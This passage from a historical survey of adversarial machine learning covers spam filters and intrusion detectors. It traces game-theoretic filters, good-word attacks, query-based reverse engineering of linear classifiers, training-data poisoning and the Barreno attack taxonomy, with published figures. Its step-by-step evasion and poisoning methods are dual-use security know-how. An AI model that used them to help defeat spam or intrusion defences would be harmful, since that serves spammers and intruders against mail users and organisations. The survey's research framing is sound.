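A real spammer would respond to the new filter. To simulate this, Dalvi and colleagues had the spammer observe the current filter's decisions at the end of each round, train her own naive Bayes filter on them, and design her next disguises to get past that copy. The copies performed about as well as the filters they imitated.

In the added-words version on Ling-Spam, the players never settled on fixed strategies, and the filter's average utility kept alternating between two values. For example, "meeting" and "thesis" might be the best good words in one round. The spammer adds them to her messages, so they appear in a lot of spam and the retrained filter stops treating them as signs of legitimate mail. She then switches to other words, so "meeting" and "thesis" again appear mainly in legitimate mail. Retraining turns them back into good words, and she returns to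 them.

The aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the cycle shows that retraining on the latest attack can undo what the filter learned from the previous one. A filter that kept older spam in its training data might avoid this, though Dalvi and colleagues did not test one.

### What the defence takes for granted

In the model, both players know everything about each other, including the filter's scores, the spammer's costs and what each outcome is worth to them. Dalvi and colleagues admitted that this is unlikely in practice but thought each side could make a rough guess. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues noted that the strategy is optimal only under this and some other conditions. An attacker without this knowledge has to learn about the filter in some other way, such as by sending it test messages.

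Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, considered the assumption of full knowledge unrealistic for security and tested what happens when a filter's assumptions about the attacker are wrong. Their own filter treats the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs as uncertain. It simulates many possible attackers and weights each possible original message by how many of them would have turned it into the one that arrived. They compared it with a version that assumes full knowledge, using 4,601 e-mails and an attacker who could add one word. The two did about equally well when the attacker behaved almost as expected. As the attacker's beliefs moved further from what the filters assumed, the full-knowledge version lost accuracy, while theirs stayed above 87%. A rough estimate of the attacker may therefore be enough, but only if the filter accounts for the uncertainty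 in that estimate.

Naveiro and colleagues also returned to Ling-Spam with an attacker who could add up to two words. Naive Bayes missed all the spam, while their filter missed 5.7%, which supports the basic idea of working back to the original message. Their filter still blocked 3.9% of legitimate mail, almost the same as the 4.0% for naive Bayes. It reduced false positives on two other collections, but not every such filter achieves the near-perfect record that Dalvi and colleagues reported.

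A more serious problem is that the spammer in the model does not know about the defence. She designs her disguise to beat naive Bayes, and the aware filter is designed to catch that disguise. In the toy example, a spammer who knew about the aware filter would send "order cheap watches", which would get through at no cost to her.

Barreno and colleagues objected in 2010 that the defence works against optimal attacks and not against others. If a spammer changes nothing, the aware filter misclassifies some messages that the original filter got right. These errors come from the same assumption that reduces false positives. Dalvi and colleagues explain that reduction by saying that a spammer is unlikely to send her message unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate. This inference is risky in a real mailbox, which receives mail from careless spammers as well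 as careful ones. The error table has no row for the aware filter on unaltered spam, so it does not show how large the problem is. Blocking every message that either filter classifies as spam would solve it, but would also bring back the original filter's false positives.

Poorly chosen disguises cause a similar problem. A spammer who adds all four good words to "order cheap watches" incurs a cost of 4 instead of 3.5 and still gets past the plain filter. The aware filter does not count "order cheap watches" as a possible original of the disguised message, because a spammer who minimised her costs would have disguised it differently. It therefore underestimates how likely the message is to be spam and may let it through.

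The defence also needs clean training data that shows what spam looked like before anyone disguised it. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the spammer has not tampered with this data. That may be true of a carefully checked collection, but it is harder to guarantee for a filter that keeps learning from incoming mail, since spammers write part of that mail.

Dalvi and colleagues presented the paper as a first step and named many of these limits themselves. They wanted to extend the model to players who know little about each other, attackers who make mistakes, several attackers at once and classifiers other than naive Bayes. They also pointed out that some attackers deliberately try to cause false positives and that catching some attacks may deter others, neither of which the model covers. They thought people would always have to step in regularly, for instance to give the filter new features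 between rounds, because adversaries are resourceful and unpredictable.

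## Good-word attacks and reverse engineering by queries, 2004 to 2005

Dalvi and colleagues modeled a spammer who knows every score in the filter. Real spammers did not have this information, so they had to guess which words would help a message pass the filter or test their guesses by sending mail. Researchers in 2004 and 2005 measured how well each approach worked and how many test messages a spammer would need.

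### What spammers were already doing

In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) explained that spammers can get past a Bayesian filter (naive Bayes or a close relative) only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones. Spammers removed bad words by misspelling them, as in "V1agra" and "V i a g r a", both reported in Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, and added good words by pasting in unrelated text. In *Random Acts of Spamness*, Delio (2004) quoted an advertisement for a sexual stimulant that contained the words "Daphnia blue-crested fish cattle".

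Graham had argued in 2002 that adding words to spam would rarely get it past a filter. A word can outweigh "cheap" or "viagra" only if it is unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, as names of friends and terms from work often are. These words differ from person to person, and Graham thought spammers had no way to find them.

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the POPFile spam filter, tested this and presented the results at the 2004 MIT Spam Conference. According to his later account in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), he first added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

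Graham-Cumming then gave the attacker feedback through a web bug, an image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the message. The sender learns from the request which message arrived. He used the words from the messages that got through to train a second Bayesian filter. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. He called the method without feedback passive and the one with feedback active.

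Ten thousand messages is far too many for one recipient, and Graham-Cumming himself considered the attack impractical. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), thought it might still be useful against a large group sharing one filter.

Good words are personal, as Graham said, but many also appear in public, where spammers could find them with less effort. In a mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that about 40% of the uncommon words near his e-mail address in public were "pure ham", ham being the usual name for legitimate mail. This method worked less well than test messages, but a spammer could collect the words while harvesting addresses.

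### Adding common words without feedback

Wittel and Wu tested whether a spammer could do without personal words. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They then took a very short spyware-remover advertisement that both filters detected and added 10 to 400 words to it. They drew the words from either a dictionary or a list of common English words, and made 1,000 versions for each number of words.

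The table gives SpamBayes's verdicts as spam / unsure / legitimate.

| Words added | Dictionary words | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Adding the original advertisement to the training data helped only a little. With 100 common words, SpamBayes still accepted 735 of the 1,000 versions. But CRM114 caught every message in the experiment, and common words even raised its median spam score. An attack that works on one filter may therefore fail on another, and a spammer without feedback can't tell which filter a recipient uses.

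The SpamBayes result was controversial. Graham-Cumming notes that the test messages had minimal headers, and most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers. *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* (Meyer, 2004), posted to the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, reports a rerun of the attack. Adding 50 common words got 319 of 1,000 messages accepted as legitimate, and adding 100 got 781 accepted. The vulnerability was therefore not limited to Wittel and Wu's setup, although Meyer's filter gave the original message a lower spam score (0.93) than theirs had (1.0).

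### Finding good words with test messages

Lowd and Meek studied good-word attacks using far more mail and measured passive and active attacks on the same scale. They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy (maxent) filter. Both are linear classifiers, but maxent's weights are fitted specifically to predict the labels of the training messages. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, maxent missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

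To compare the attacks, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights summed to −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through. The most negative weight was −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in maxent, so a spammer would need at least eight words against naive Bayes, but two might be enough against maxent if she could find them.

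Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. Common English words worked better, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the words.

The best passive method looked for words that were much more common in ordinary English than in spam. The spammer could estimate both frequencies from public text collections. Using Reuters news articles from 1987, she needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 735 against maxent. Using 1992 messages from the Usenet discussion network, she needed 257 against naive Bayes and 149 against maxent. Without feedback, she could not know which list to use.

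In an active attack, she sends test messages to an account that the filter protects. Against the toy filter from the first section, which blocks any score above 0, she starts with "meeting schedule regards", which gets through, and deletes one word at a time. Even the empty message gets through, with a score of 0. She then adds words from her advertisement until "order" raises the score to 0.5 and the filter blocks the message. This message is only just spam, so she can test any other word by adding it. If the message then gets through, the word is good. This method finds all four good words in the toy filter, although it would miss a good word with a score of −0.3.

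Lowd and Meek call this method First-N because it stops at the first N good words. A second method, Best-N, is meant to find the strongest good words by testing them against bad words. If the spammer adds "affordable" to the test message, its score rises to 0.8. Adding either "meeting" or "thesis" still gets the message through, but adding "regards" or "schedule" does not, so "meeting" and "thesis" must be stronger.

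| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maxent: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive attack | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

These are the numbers of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. Maxent was the more accurate filter on ordinary mail but much easier to defeat with test messages, because it relied more heavily on a few words. When Lowd and Meek limited the size of maxent's weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, but maxent was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

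Best-N makes more sense for large mailings than for small ones. Against the maxent filter, it takes about 65,000 more test messages than First-N but adds 11 fewer words to each advertisement. That is a reasonable trade for a spammer with 10 million messages to send. For a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts, Lowd and Meek thought that even 10,000 test messages might be too many.

### The cheapest message that gets through

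A good-word list can help a spammer with many different advertisements, but the spammer can't tell from it the smallest change that would get a particular advertisement past the filter. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* formulated finding that change as a mathematical problem, adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts. She can submit any other input and learn only whether the classifier blocks it, which is known as a membership query. She also has a cost function a(x). In the linear version, Lowd and Meek measure the cost from the base instance b, the message that makes the best sales pitch:

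a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − bᵢ|

The weight aᵢ is the cost per unit of change in feature i. The attacker wants an accepted input with the minimal adversarial cost:

MAC(c, a) = min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0

where c(x) = 0 means that the classifier accepts x. There is no limit on the size of the change. She simply wants the cheapest one that works.

A type of classifier is ACRE learnable if some algorithm always finds such an input with a polynomial number of queries. The number of queries must grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which depends on the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two inputs. Trying every combination of words is not polynomial, since 20 words allow about a million combinations and 40 allow about a trillion. If the algorithm always finds an accepted input whose cost is at most k times the minimum, the type of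 classifier is ACRE k-learnable.

Some classifiers are not learnable in this sense. Suppose a classifier accepts only two inputs, and the attacker already knows the one that is less useful to her. All other inputs are blocked, so she can find the second only by luck or by trying almost everything. Linear classifiers are much easier to attack because she can learn something from each answer about inputs she has not tried.

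### Attacking a linear classifier with continuous features

If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can measure the weights one by one:

1. She starts with the blocked input and changes one feature at a time to match the accepted input. At some point the verdict changes, so the last feature she changed must matter.
2. She adjusts that feature by repeatedly halving the interval in which the verdict changes, until she is almost exactly on the boundary. Finding one value among a million this way takes about 20 queries.
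3. She moves the same feature one unit into the accepted side. For every other feature, she then finds how far it has to move to get the input blocked again. The shorter the distance, the larger the weight.
4. She returns to the base instance and changes only the feature with the largest weight per unit of cost, until the classifier accepts the input.

Changing one feature is enough because the score and the cost are both linear. Suppose a classifier blocks an input when its score, 2u + 3v, exceeds 12. The base instance has u = 4 and v = 4, and changing u costs 1 per unit while changing v costs 2. The score has to fall from 20 to 12. Lowering u by 4 does this at a cost of 4. Lowering v instead costs about 5.3, and any mixture costs something in between.

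The attacker can measure the weights as precisely as she likes, so Lowd and Meek prove that these classifiers are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable. With ε = 0.01, her cost is at most 1% above the minimum. The proof requires that she can change one feature by as much as necessary, which is impossible when features record only whether a word is present or absent.

### Attacking a linear classifier with words

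When the features are words, it can be hard even to find out whether one affects the classification. A word with a tiny weight changes the result only if the rest of the message scores almost exactly the threshold. Finding such a message can require finding a set of numbers that adds up to a given total, which is another version of the knapsack problem. Lowd and Meek's attack therefore avoids measuring the weights. It assumes that all word additions and deletions are equally undesirable to the attacker, and it starts with the accepted message and makes it more like the advertisement.

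The attacker first undoes any change that isn't necessary to get the message through. She then tries replacing two changes with a single different one. She repeats both steps until neither works. For "order cheap watches" in the toy filter, the search might go like this:

| Step | Message | Score | Changes from the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with an accepted message | meeting schedule regards | −2.9 | 6 |
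| Restore "order" and "cheap" | order cheap meeting schedule regards | −0.4 | 4 |
| Delete "cheap" instead of adding "schedule" and "regards" | order meeting | −1.0 | 3 |

No two changes lower the score by the necessary 4.0, so three is the minimum here. In general, the search never ends with more than twice the minimum. To see why, suppose that the cheapest disguise makes m changes but the search stops with more than 2m. The m changes together close the gap between the advertisement and the threshold, so the best of them closes at least 1/m of it. In the attacker's message every change is necessary, so if she undid one, the others, of which there are at least 2m, would no longer close the gap. If she sorts 2m of these into m pairs, at least one pair must close less than 1/m of the gap. She could replace that pair with the best change from the cheaper disguise and still get through, so the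 search would not have stopped. (The full proof also deals with changes that the two messages have in common.)

"Order meeting" is the solution with the fewest word changes, but it no longer mentions watches. Giving each word its own weight would prevent this, but the proof for words does not cover unequal weights.

Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list, using the Hotmail filters from their other study. These are the medians:

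| Filter and words available to the attacker | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes, 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maxent, 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maxent, 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 |

More than half of the solutions had a cost at most 17% above the minimum, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50%, well below the theoretical limit of 100%. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maxent in which the attack could not start because no change to the words in the body altered the classification.

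A polynomial number of queries can still be impractically large. One attack on naive Bayes took almost 6.5 million queries to disguise a single message. The median was 261,000, about four times what Best-N needed to find a word list that works on many messages. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected that knowledge of spam would greatly reduce the number of queries.

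### Paying for information

In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer's only costs are for edits. Lowd and Meek's attacker also incurs costs for queries, but ACRE's cost function, a(x), leaves them out. ACRE only limits the queries to a polynomial number. Lowd and Meek come closer to a real budget when they discuss mailing sizes, because they compare the cost of test messages with the savings on every advertisement. ACRE also leaves out the gain from a delivered message, so it does not show whether a spammer would find the lowest-cost disguise worth using.

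The model still assumes that the attacker knows a good deal. She must guess the features and work out how much each change would harm her aims. The classifier also has to stay the same while she tests it. Lowd and Meek left open what happens when a filter gives inconsistent answers or is retrained.

### Limiting feedback, retraining and tolerant matching

An obvious defence was to cut off the spammer's feedback. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, Atwood welcomed a change to Microsoft's Outlook Express that disabled web bugs by blocking images in messages from people outside the user's address book. Graham-Cumming also recommended that mail servers withhold delivery-failure reports and error messages, and thought that an active attack without feedback was trivial to defeat. That may be true for a personal filter, but if a large mail service uses one filter for everybody, a spammer can open an account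 and see which messages reach the inbox. Cutting off feedback also doesn't stop passive attacks, which don't need it.

A filter could also give deliberately unreliable answers. Lowd and Meek doubted that this would help much, because the spammer could repeat each test and average the results, while the filter would make more mistakes on ordinary mail.

Frequent retraining was the only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found. They disguised spam with words from lists of 1,000 good words, adding as many as 100 to each message. Naive Bayes then blocked 63% less spam with First-N words and 87% less with Best-N words, while maxent blocked almost none. After they retrained the filters on other messages disguised with the same lists, both returned to roughly their original performance or slightly better.

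In this experiment, the spammer did not look for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that a filter could retrain faster than spammers could find new word lists. Retraining also lets spammers influence what the filter learns. Stern, Mason and Shepherd put common English words into training spam in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004). Graham-Cumming reports that in one of their tests, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%.

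Misspellings required a different defence. In *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching in Explicit Feature Space*, Sculley, Wachman and Brodley (2006) adapted a method that biologists had developed to compare mutating genes. Their filter looks for similar sequences of characters instead of whole words, so it can recognise a word even if the spammer has added, removed or replaced some letters. A later paper, *Relaxed Online SVMs*, reported that exact runs of four characters gave the best results on spam and also provided some protection against misspellings. "Viagra" and "V1agra" both contain "agra", for example. But "v.i.a.g.r.a" shares no four-character run with either, so this simpler version can still miss a word with dots between its letters.

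Tolerant matching does not stop spammers from adding correctly spelled good words. If "meeting" is evidence of legitimate mail, so are the character sequences in it. Sculley and colleagues' filter is also a linear classifier, the type that Lowd and Meek had shown how to attack. Lowd and Meek's proof for words does not directly apply to character sequences, because these overlap and a spammer cannot change one without affecting its neighbours.

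## The three-axis taxonomy of attacks, 2006 to 2011

By 2006, researchers knew how to disguise intrusions, pad spam with good words and find a filter's weights with test messages, but they had no common terms for comparing these attacks. Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a set of terms that year in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, using an intrusion detector as their main example. They reserved "attack" for attempts to make the learning system fail, and called a break-in to the computer it protects an "intrusion". Someone who floods a detector with false alarms is therefore attacking it even if no intrusion follows.

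The group's 2010 paper, *The security of machine learning*, applied the scheme to spam, used it to sort the earlier literature and developed it into a formal game between attacker and defender.

### Influence, security violation and specificity

The taxonomy classifies an attack by what the attacker can influence, what kind of harm the attack causes, and how narrowly it targets specific inputs.

| Axis | Options |
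|---|---|
| Influence | **Causative:** she controls some of the training data. **Exploratory:** she leaves training alone and exploits or probes the trained classifier. |
| Security violation | **Integrity:** harmful inputs get through as false negatives. **Availability:** legitimate use fails, usually because of false positives. |
| Specificity | **Targeted:** she cares about one particular input. **Indiscriminate:** she cares about a broad class of inputs. |

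The three choices are independent, so they produce eight classes of attack.

The definition of availability changed between the two papers. In 2006 it covered any attack that caused so many false positives and false negatives that the system became unusable. Under that definition, an attack that made a filter miss nearly all spam could count as either an integrity or an availability violation. The 2010 definition mostly removes this overlap by linking availability to denying legitimate use.

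### Eight attacks on a spam filter

To illustrate the classes, Barreno and colleagues described four scenarios in 2010, each with a targeted and an indiscriminate version.

In a causative integrity attack, a spammer prepares the filter for a future campaign. For example, before sending the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", she sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine words, so a filter that ignores word order cannot tell them apart. Once the filter has learned to associate these words with legitimate mail, she sends the advertisement. The attack is targeted if she needs to deliver that particular advertisement, and indiscriminate if any of many variants will do. The attack works only if the filter retrains on her messages before the campaign begins, and it is harder with words like "Viagra", which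 are already strong evidence of spam.

In a causative availability attack, the spammer sends spam that also contains ordinary words. The filter learns to treat those words as evidence of spam and starts to block legitimate messages. With enough spam containing "meeting" and "thesis", for example, both words would get positive scores in the toy filter. A targeted attacker might want to stop a competitor from receiving a customer's order. An indiscriminate attacker tries to block so much normal mail that the user switches the filter off and sees all the spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes useless in this way with access to only 1% of the training messages (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, 2008).

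Most real spammers were already using exploratory integrity attacks. The spammer changes the headers or replaces common spam words with rarer synonyms until the message gets through. In a targeted attack she has one advertisement to deliver, while in an indiscriminate attack she can try changes to several campaigns and continue with whichever succeeds. Sending many test messages may attract attention, however.

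In the exploratory availability scenario, the attacker sends spam to other people with the victim's address as the sender. The victim then receives so many delivery failure notices, out-of-office replies and angry complaints that they can no longer find important messages. The targeted version floods one person's inbox, while the indiscriminate version might flood any of several inboxes at an organisation.

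### The game behind the taxonomy

The axes also determine the rules of a game. The attacker's influence determines what moves she has:

| Step | Exploratory game | Causative game |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's move | Choose a learning algorithm H | Choose a learning algorithm H |
| Attacker's move | Choose a procedure A_E for producing new inputs | Choose A_E and a procedure A_T for influencing the training data |
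| Training distribution | P_T is fixed | P_T ← A_T |
| Training | Draw data X from P_T; f ← H(X) | Draw data X from P_T; f ← H(X) |
| New inputs | P_E ← A_E(X, f); draw inputs E from P_E | P_E ← A_E(X, f); draw inputs E from P_E |
| Total cost | Σ cost(x, f(x), y) over E | Σ cost(x, f(x), y) over E |

In both games, the defender commits to a learning algorithm before seeing the attacker's data. Training then produces the classifier f. The attacker's procedure A_E can use f and the training data X to choose the distribution of new inputs, which breaks the stationarity assumption. In practice, how much she knows about f and X depends on the application, and A_E may include sending test messages to learn more. In a causative attack, she also affects f through A_T. If the game repeats, both players can use what they learned in earlier rounds.

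In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer designs her disguise for the original filter and cannot respond to the adversary-aware one. In Barreno and colleagues' notation, her A_E cannot depend on the final f. Their exploratory game lets her respond to the final filter, so it is a harder test for the defender.

The other two axes determine which errors have a high cost. In the invented example below, the attacker sells watches, and each number is the defender's cost if the filter makes that error. A zero means only that the error is not part of the attacker's aim.

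| Attack | Watch advertisement accepted | Other spam accepted | Competitor's order blocked | Other legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted integrity | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indiscriminate integrity | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted availability | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Indiscriminate availability | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An indiscriminate integrity attack is easier than a targeted one, because the attacker can use any harmful input that the classifier accepts and send it repeatedly. But an availability attack is harder when it is indiscriminate, because she has to disrupt a large share of legitimate use instead of blocking a single message. In the intrusion examples from 2006, an indiscriminate causative attacker has to get only one intrusion accepted to violate integrity, but to violate availability she has to cause enough errors to make the detector unusable.

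Specificity can also affect the choice of defence. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested adding randomness to the boundary between normal and harmful inputs as a defence against targeted attacks. A small shift in the boundary can change the verdict on the one input a targeted attacker needs, but an indiscriminate attacker can use another input instead. The researchers called their proposed defences speculative and warned that randomness would also increase errors on ordinary inputs.

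### Assumptions about the attacker

By default, the attacker in the 2010 paper can create any input she likes. She knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data, for example from watching network traffic while the detector was learning. Barreno and colleagues allow for exceptions. She cannot choose the labels if people carefully label the training data by hand, and routers may alter or reorder packets she sends over a network.

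Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker, which is cautious, but they also note that protecting a classifier against the worst case generally makes it less effective on average. A defender who prepares for an unrealistically strong attacker may therefore give up accuracy without any benefit.

For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues assume that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker to a similar degree, and vice versa. Dalvi and colleagues do not assume this, because their model gives the two sides separate utilities. Barreno and colleagues state that their arguments extend easily to other cost functions, so the taxonomy does not depend on the assumption.

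### Where the earlier attacks belong

One of the oldest results in the 2010 survey is a theorem that Kearns and Li published in 1993. They considered an attacker with complete control over a fraction β of the training examples and a learner that has to keep its error rate below ε. In general, the attacker can prevent the learner from succeeding if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

If the allowed error rate is 5%, control over about 4.8% of the examples is enough. The theorem covers all four causative classes because it holds regardless of which errors the attacker wants.

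The survey places the earlier work as follows:

| Class | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Kearns and Li; attacks on systems that learn worm signatures | Kearns and Li; attacks on worm-signature systems and SpamBayes |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Kearns and Li; attacks on worm-signature systems | Kearns and Li; attacks on worm-signature systems and SpamBayes |
| Exploratory, targeted | Tan, Killourhy and Maxion; Wittel and Wu; both papers by Lowd and Meek | Denial-of-service attacks on systems without learning |
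| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Polymorphic blending; Wittel and Wu; Lowd and Meek's good words | Denial-of-service attacks on systems without learning |

Almost all the attacks in the previous sections are exploratory integrity attacks. Good-word attacks appear in two rows of the survey's table because a spammer can use good words to disguise one advertisement or many. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* appears only in the targeted row because its attacker starts from one message and looks for the version she likes best among those that evade the filter. Wagner and Soto's mimicry attacks are not in the table, but the survey's text discusses them under exploratory integrity.

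### Why exploratory availability attacks were rare

The exploratory availability boxes contain no attacks on a learned classifier. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues gave an example only for the targeted version, finding a set of inputs that the learner misclassifies, and left the indiscriminate version blank. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues suspected that an attacker who wanted to deny service but could not influence training had better options, such as overwhelming a server with traffic.

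Causing false positives is also difficult in practice for an attacker who does not tamper with training, because she can usually change only her own inputs, and false positives involve other people's. She might discover that the toy filter blocks "cheap meeting", but she cannot make someone's colleague write it.

Barreno and colleagues imagined two ways around this. The first involves an intrusion prevention system, which detects intrusions and blocks the computers they come from. An attacker could send it intrusions that appear to come from an innocent computer, and the system would then block that computer. The other exploits slow processing. Spam filters that examine images can take much longer over a message than filters that read only text, so an attacker could send many messages with images to delay or even stop other mail.

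In both cases, the classifier can be right about every input the attacker sends. The intrusions are real, and the harm comes from the policy of blocking their forged source. The images may be spam that the filter identifies correctly but too slowly. The classifier can also be right about the flood of messages in the spam scenario, because they really are replies. Improving the classifier's accuracy would not prevent any of these attacks. A defender would have to verify where traffic comes from or limit how much work each message can cause.

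### Privacy and more detailed attackers

In 2011, Huang, Joseph and colleagues added privacy to the taxonomy as a third security violation in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which shares its title with the 2020 review mentioned earlier. An attacker violates privacy if she uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information, such as the contents of its training data. Barreno and colleagues had raised this possibility as a research question in 2010, pointing out that the way a spam filter treats certain words could reveal what its users write about and who writes to them.

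A privacy attack does not require a classification error. It can be exploratory, if the attacker only queries the classifier, or causative, if she plants training examples that make it reveal something about the others. Huang and colleagues recommended a defence called differential privacy. Suppose that two databases, D₁ and D₂, differ in only one record, and that a procedure M adds random noise before releasing a result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible result t,

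log [P(M(D₁) = t) / P(M(D₂) = t)] ≤ ε

With ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. If ε is small enough, even an attacker who knows every other record and has unlimited computing power is very unlikely to identify the last one from a limited number of results. More privacy requires more noise, which makes the results less accurate. Unlike the original three axes, this definition lets a defender state how much protection the system provides as a number.

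Huang and colleagues also described the attacker's capabilities in more detail. They distinguished two ways of limiting what she can do to the data:

- **Insertion:** she can add a small number of examples and choose their contents freely. This suits spam, because a spammer can write whatever she likes but controls only part of the mail that a filter learns from.
- **Alteration:** she can change any or all of the examples, but only to a limited degree. This suits a detector that measures the volume of network traffic, because she can add traffic of her own but cannot control everyone else's.

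The alteration model limits the total size of a change, much as a norm bound does. In the traffic example, the limits exist because network links have a maximum capacity, the attacker cannot delay or remove other people's traffic, and she wants to avoid notice until her main attack.

Practical details of this kind can also rule out classes of attack. Huang and colleagues thought it would be hard to trick the user of a personal spam filter into labelling spam as legitimate, and easier to make the user label an odd but legitimate-looking message as spam. They therefore studied availability attacks on SpamBayes rather than integrity attacks that need spam labelled as legitimate, which they considered unrealistic. Those integrity attacks would be more realistic against a large webmail service, where spammers can open accounts and label messages themselves.

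They were also more cautious about assuming a very powerful attacker. Following a principle that the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, they argued that security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. An attacker will probably know the learning algorithm and can often guess the features. But an attacker who also knows all the data can reconstruct the classifier exactly, so assuming this much knowledge may overstate the danger. They thought it more reasonable to assume that some of the data stays secret, since many systems already protect their users' data separately.

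### Types of attack without a measure of strength

The taxonomy covers only classifiers with two classes, harmful and harmless. Barreno and colleagues chose this limit because most security systems make this basic decision, and because it is not obvious how to extend the analysis of errors to more classes. If a program that reads handwritten digits mistakes a 3 for an 8, the error is neither a false positive nor a false negative, so the distinction between integrity and availability does not clearly apply.

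The axes also don't divide attacks cleanly into eight categories. Barreno and colleagues call each axis a spectrum, especially specificity. An attacker might want to block one message, all mail from one company or everything written in French, and the definitions don't set a limit on what counts as "targeted". In their examples, the word refers to one message in the attacks on the filter's verdicts but to one inbox in the flood of replies. Influence is also a matter of degree, since controlling 1% of the training data is very different from controlling half of it.

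A bigger limitation is that two attacks in the same class can differ greatly in difficulty. A spammer needed 735 words from one public source to get half of the blocked spam past Lowd and Meek's maxent filter, but only 9 words from the best active attack. Both are exploratory integrity attacks. A defender who knows only an attack's class cannot tell which filter would resist it better or whether a proposed defence is worth adopting.

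The group recognised this problem from the beginning and listed the measurement of attacks among the open questions in 2006. They also solved one simplified case, in which a detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data and accepts everything inside it. The detector then adds the accepted inputs to its training data and calculates a new average. An attacker who wants it to accept a particular intrusion can keep placing inputs at the edge of the sphere nearest to that intrusion, so that the sphere gradually moves towards it. If the detector starts with N ordinary examples, moving the sphere by D times its radius takes at least

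N · (eᴰ − 1)

attack inputs. With 1,000 ordinary examples, moving it by one radius takes at least 1,719 inputs, and moving it by three takes at least 19,086. The number grows so quickly because the detector never discards old data, which makes the average harder and harder to move. Huang and colleagues pointed out that this also makes the detector slow to adapt to innocent changes. The calculation produces a real measure of the attacker's effort, but only for a detector that Barreno and colleagues had simplified to make the mathematics possible.

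For evasion, Huang and colleagues thought that Lowd and Meek's theory measured the wrong thing, because a real spammer needs only a good-enough message and may not be able to send a polynomial number of queries. They proposed measuring how far she can reduce her cost with a fixed number of queries. They still called the 2006 taxonomy qualitative, as did *A Framework for Secure Learning* (2019), a textbook chapter that built on it.

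### What errors cost in intrusion detection

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson considered security from the point of view of the people who run detectors. They asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect network intrusions despite years of research. One of their answers was that errors do so much harm. Every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can be even worse, since one compromised machine may endanger an entire organisation.

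Sommer and Paxson contrasted this with fields where machine learning had done well. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little. A spam filter's only serious error is blocking legitimate mail, so its developer can tune it to avoid that error and let some spam through. The developer of an intrusion detector has less room for such a compromise because false alarms and missed attacks are both serious.

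This matters for the taxonomy because the same attack can do much more damage in one system than in another. In the first section's example, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of a million daily connections produced about 10,000 false alarms a day. An availability attack that raised the rate to 2% would add 10,000 daily investigations, even if the detector still caught every intrusion. The same increase in errors would probably go unnoticed in a shop's recommendation system.

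Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to decide on a threat model before building a detector, by considering where the detector would run, how much harm a missed attack would do, how skilled the attackers would be and how likely they were to try to evade detection. An organisation that expects to be targeted individually needs to prepare for much more sophisticated attacks than one that faces only automated attacks sent to everybody.

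## Attacks that make a learned filter unusable, 2006 to 2009

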